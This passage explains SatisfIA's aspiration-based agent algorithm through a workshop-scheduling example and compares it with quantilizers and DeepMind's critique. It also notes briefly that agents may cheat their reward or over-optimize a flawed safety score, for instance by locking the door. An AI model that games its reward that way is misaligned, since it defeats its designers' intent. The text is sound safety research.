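The agent plans with a model called a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. Each step adds an amount to each criterion, and the totals make up the outcome vector. In the workshop, suppose each of the ten hours is a step in which the workers can make a chair, make a stool or rest. The planner wants (4,2) on average, so the aspiration set is a single point for now.

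The agent first needs to know what it can achieve. The feasibility set of a state contains every average outcome that some policy can reach from that state. With ten hours left, the set is the familiar triangle of feasible plans.

With many criteria, feasibility sets can have a very large number of corners, so Dima and colleagues work with a simpler shape inside each one. For d criteria, the agent picks d + 1 reference policies and uses the region that their average outcomes span, which is a triangle for two criteria, a tetrahedron for three, and in general a simplex. In the workshop, the reference policies can be to make only chairs, to make only stools and to rest all day. Their triangle is the whole feasibility set. In other problems the simplex may cover only part of the set, and the agent then gives up some outcomes to keep the geometry simple. The agent needs a simplex that overlaps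 the aspiration set, and Dima and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the aspiration set contains a feasible point.

The agent then works out, for each action, which averages it could still reach afterwards. In the first hour, the regions and the remaining aspirations are:

| First hour | Corners of the region still reachable | Aspiration for the other nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Make a chair | (1,0), (10,0), (1,9) | (3,2) |
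| Make a stool | (0,1), (9,1), (0,10) | (4,1) |
| Rest | (0,0), (9,0), (0,9) | (4,2) |

All three regions contain (4,2), so the agent can take any of these actions and still meet its aspiration. After acting, it carries the remaining aspiration into the next state and repeats the calculation. If it rests for the first four hours, it has six hours left for six pieces of furniture. The region for resting then no longer contains (4,2), so the agent works until the end of the day.

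Sometimes no action's region contains the aspiration. Suppose the workers can change jobs only at midday, so that each half-day produces five chairs, five stools or nothing. A morning of chairs already produces one chair too many, and a morning of stools three stools too many. After a morning of rest, the workshop can make only five pieces, one too few. The agent therefore has to randomize, and it does so in four steps:

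1. It picks one candidate freely from all the actions, and one more for each reference policy from the actions that lead towards that policy's average outcome.
2. It gives each candidate its own aspiration by shifting (4,2) just far enough to fit into the candidate's region.
3. It solves a linear program for probabilities that bring the average of these aspirations back to (4,2), with as much probability as possible on the free choice.
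4. It draws one candidate with these probabilities and carries it out.

If the free choice is to rest, the morning looks like this:

| Morning | Aspiration for the whole day | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rest (free choice) | (3.13, 1.88) | 0.44 |
| Chairs | (5, 1.67) | 0.49 |
| Stools | (2.5, 5) | 0.07 |

When the aspiration set is larger than a point, the agent follows the same procedure but treats the set as a shape, which it shifts and, where necessary, shrinks to fit each region. A large set leaves more options for later steps, but a small one gives the agent more freedom in the current step, because the average of several small shapes fits more easily inside the original set. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking the set gradually until it is a point at the last step.

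An open-ended request such as "at least four chairs" covers every average from four to ten. Dima and colleagues compare an agent with such an aspiration to a satisficer, but their algorithm measures its shifts from the middle of the set, seven chairs, so the agent may well make more than four. A planner who would be content with four would do better to ask for a narrow range.

### The guarantee and its cost

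Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected outcome lies in the aspiration set if the model's probabilities are correct and two other conditions hold. The environment must have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one, which is true of the workshop because the clock only runs forward. The aspiration set must also overlap the region that the reference policies span. The explicit construction further assumes that these regions don't collapse into flatter shapes such as lines. The proof relies on the agent keeping the aspiration feasible at every step and choosing later aspirations that average out to the earlier one.

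Unlike reference-point methods, the aspiration algorithm needs a target set that contains a feasible point. If the planner asks for the unattainable (8,6), an ordinary reference-point program still returns a plan, (6,4). The aspiration algorithm returns none, because its first step is to find a feasible point in the aspiration set. The planner could widen the request to six to eight chairs and four to six stools. This square touches the triangle of feasible outcomes only at (6,4), so the agent would have to achieve that average exactly. When the target is as easy as (4,2), the aspiration agent aims at that exact point instead of going past it as a reference-point program would.

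Before acting, the agent evaluates its reference policies, which takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. It also has to find these policies, and Dima and colleagues could not prove how long that takes. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of criteria d from one to eight, in random environments with ten steps and two actions per state. On average, the agent tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies before it had a suitable set. With eight criteria, it needs at least nine policies and tried fewer than 17 on average.

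While acting, the agent solves a few small linear programs at each step. If the aspiration set is a simplex, the bound on this work grows linearly with the number of actions and with the fourth power of the number of criteria. The work at each step doesn't depend on the number of states.

However, the number of states matters a great deal beforehand. The workshop's model would need 286 states to record how many chairs and stools exist after each hour, and 352,716 to do the same for ten kinds of furniture. Dima and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning could approximate the reference policies in larger environments, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single criterion.

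Besides the simulations, they provide a video of one run in which an agent moves around a 25-square grid for ten steps and collects random amounts of two criteria. The simulations and the video illustrate the geometry and the computing time, but they don't compare the agent's behaviour with a maximizer's, so they aren't evidence that the agent causes less harm.

### What "in expectation" allows

The guarantee concerns averages, and very different days can have the same average. If the workers have to choose one job for the whole day, the only way to average (4,2) is to make ten chairs with probability 0.4, make ten stools with probability 0.2 and do nothing with probability 0.4. The planner never receives four chairs and two stools. How close the agent comes to them depends on how often it can choose:

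| Workers can change jobs | Results and probabilities | Chance of at least four chairs and two stools |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | (4,2) always | 1 |
| Every half-day | (5,0) 0.6, (5,5) 0.2, (0,5) 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Never | (10,0) 0.4, (0,10) 0.2, (0,0) 0.4 | 0 |

All three agents meet the aspiration of (4,2). For a workshop that stocks a shop over many weeks, the differences may cancel out, but they matter much more for decisions that nobody can repeat. For example, an even chance of six degrees of warming and four degrees of cooling averages one degree of warming, which is within SatisfIA's range for the climate.

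An agent that aims for an average of four chairs may also fail to make up for bad luck. Suppose that one chair in ten comes out broken, and the agent makes a chair in the first hour. Under the rule that Dima and colleagues use to carry an aspiration into the next state, the agent counts this as 0.9 chairs, the average result, and aims for 3.1 more in the remaining nine hours. It does this whether or not the chair broke, so it doesn't replace a broken one. Their general scheme would permit a better rule, under which the agent aims for three more chairs if the first one is sound and four if it is broken, since this also averages four.

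Planners can avoid much of the problem by using events that either happen or don't as criteria, so that the average of each criterion is a probability. For example, the planner could require a probability of at least 0.8 that the day ends with at least four chairs and two stools. The whole-day gamble fails this test because its probability of ending that way is zero. This is the same probability threshold that the planner used earlier with the capped score. It requires a larger model because the agent has to keep track of the furniture. Several events can have separate thresholds, so the planner could also require the probability of an accident to be at most 0.01.

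### Using the freedom that is left

SatisfIA's main argument for aspirations is that there are usually many more ways to fulfil one than to maximize something. In the workshop, there are 3,150 ways to schedule four hours of chairs, two of stools and four of rest over ten hours. There are 210 ways to reach (6,4), and only one way to make ten chairs. An agent with the easy aspiration can choose among its 3,150 schedules by other criteria, and SatisfIA proposes using safety criteria.

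Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing among actions. The agent can prefer actions with less variable results, which would help with the gambles above. It can stay close, as measured by KL divergence, to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar tasks. When its model is poor, it can prefer actions it can learn from.

The most original criterion is the disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it broke down in the worst way. For a state s, the formula is

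H(s) = log Σ_a exp(H(s,a))

where H(s,a) combines the unpredictability of the next state with the average disordering potential after it. In the workshop, each hour of free choice among three actions adds log 3, or about 1.1. Once the agent has made (4,2) with four hours left, staying open has a disordering potential of about 4.4 and closing for the day has zero. The criterion therefore favours closing, which is sensible behaviour for a machine that has finished its job.

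However, an agent that strictly minimized its disordering potential would gain by locking the door, because customers who come and go also make the future less predictable. A cruder criterion, such as preferring rest whenever the aspiration allows it, would make the agent idle for four hours and leave no slack for mistakes in the last six. An agent that optimizes a safety criterion is again optimizing a score that may be flawed, as the capped program did with its tie-breaker.

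Dima and colleagues recognize this danger and advise against fully maximizing or minimizing any safety criterion. They combine the criteria into one loss and choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−β · loss), where a larger β favors low-loss actions more strongly. With one action of loss 0 and one of loss 1, the agent picks the safer action 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5. They also randomize because a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

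That last argument depends on how rare harmful actions are. If one action has loss 0 and a hundred have loss 1, the agent picks the safe one 3% of the time with β at 1, and 60% with β at 5. Raising β makes the safe action more likely in this example, but it brings the agent closer to strict minimization, which inherits all the weaknesses of the loss function. No single value of β suits every list of actions.

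This rule also solves an optimization problem, since its probabilities minimize the average loss minus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its choices. The algorithm also optimizes when it searches for reference policies and when it gives its free choice as much probability as possible. The design still optimizes, but it removes the reward for pushing the listed criteria past the aspiration set and weakens the pressure to optimize the safety criteria. If the loss leaves out something important, the agent has no particular reason to destroy it, but nothing in the algorithm protects it either.

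### Quantilizers and the cost in performance

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, also rely on randomness. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a person might plausibly take, by expected value and picks at random from the top few percent. Suppose the base distribution for the workshop gives all 66 whole-number plans equal probability, and the agent ranks plans by their total amount of furniture. The top sixth consists of the eleven plans that use all ten hours, so a quantilizer that picks from the top sixth never picks (4,2). It has no target and still ranks plans with more furniture higher.

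A quantilizer limits the chance of picking something bizarre. If one of the eleven plans would wreck a machine, the base distribution picks it once in 66 times and the quantilizer once in eleven. Picking from the top sixth makes any action at most six times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and warns that shrinking the chosen fraction appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without much notice.

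In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that the benefits of satisficers and quantilizers would justify the loss of performance. They expect "a significant performance cost" because these designs restrict the agent's planning and execution everywhere. They do think limiting optimization might help, because an agent probably has to search harder to find a way of cheating its reward than to find the intended behaviour.

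The objection is strongest for tasks where more is always valuable, such as finding a better drug. An agent that stops at an adequate drug gives up real value, and developers who compete on results will notice. The objection is weaker for an agent that has to deliver four chairs, because the customer gains nothing if a maximizer delivers six. Work on satisficing bandits has also shown that an agent can sometimes learn to meet an easy target more efficiently. The restriction on planning applies less to Dima and colleagues' agent, which examines all the consequences in its model before acting. However, that agent needs an exact model, and its randomizing can produce erratic results.

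The same document gives some support to bounded goals by recommending that AI systems get well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources. It suggests that this would sacrifice little value, since most of the work people want from AI takes expertise more than autonomy. An aspiration set is one way to state such a task. The researchers prefer another form of limited optimization, which trains an agent on short-term results and an overseer's approval of its plans. They cite experiments in which this method avoided cheating over several steps. They acknowledge that most other methods in this group have not been tested in frontier AI systems, and that more experiments are needed to measure the trade-off between safety and performance. Their judgement on satisficers is therefore an expectation, as is SatisfIA's claim that aspirations make agents safer.

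### Work since 2024

SatisfIA also published its ideas in a series of online posts, which Heitzig (2024) collected under the title *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. As of November 2025, the series had five posts, all at least a year old. Dima and colleagues' corrections of February 2025 were minor.

Heitzig has meanwhile taken up a different objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. A person's power is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of goals the person could reliably achieve. For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If the designer sets the preference for reliability to 2, a person whose only choice is between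 two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has no power. The agent adds up these measures over people and time, giving extra weight to those with the least power.

Unlike an aspiration agent, this agent has a single score, and a higher score is always better. SatisfIA's website advises against this design for powerful systems. Heitzig and Potham limit the danger of over-optimization by having the agent maximize softly. If one action has a long-term value of −1 and another −2, the agent picks the better one twice as often when its parameter β is 1, and 1,024 times as often when β is 10. They say that softly maximizing such a measure might be beneficial, and safer than maximizing utility directly.

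*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues with this approach and still presents its benefits as hypotheses. One of its proposals addresses the risk that people come to depend on the agent. Designers could make the agent assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random or even working to reduce human power, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.
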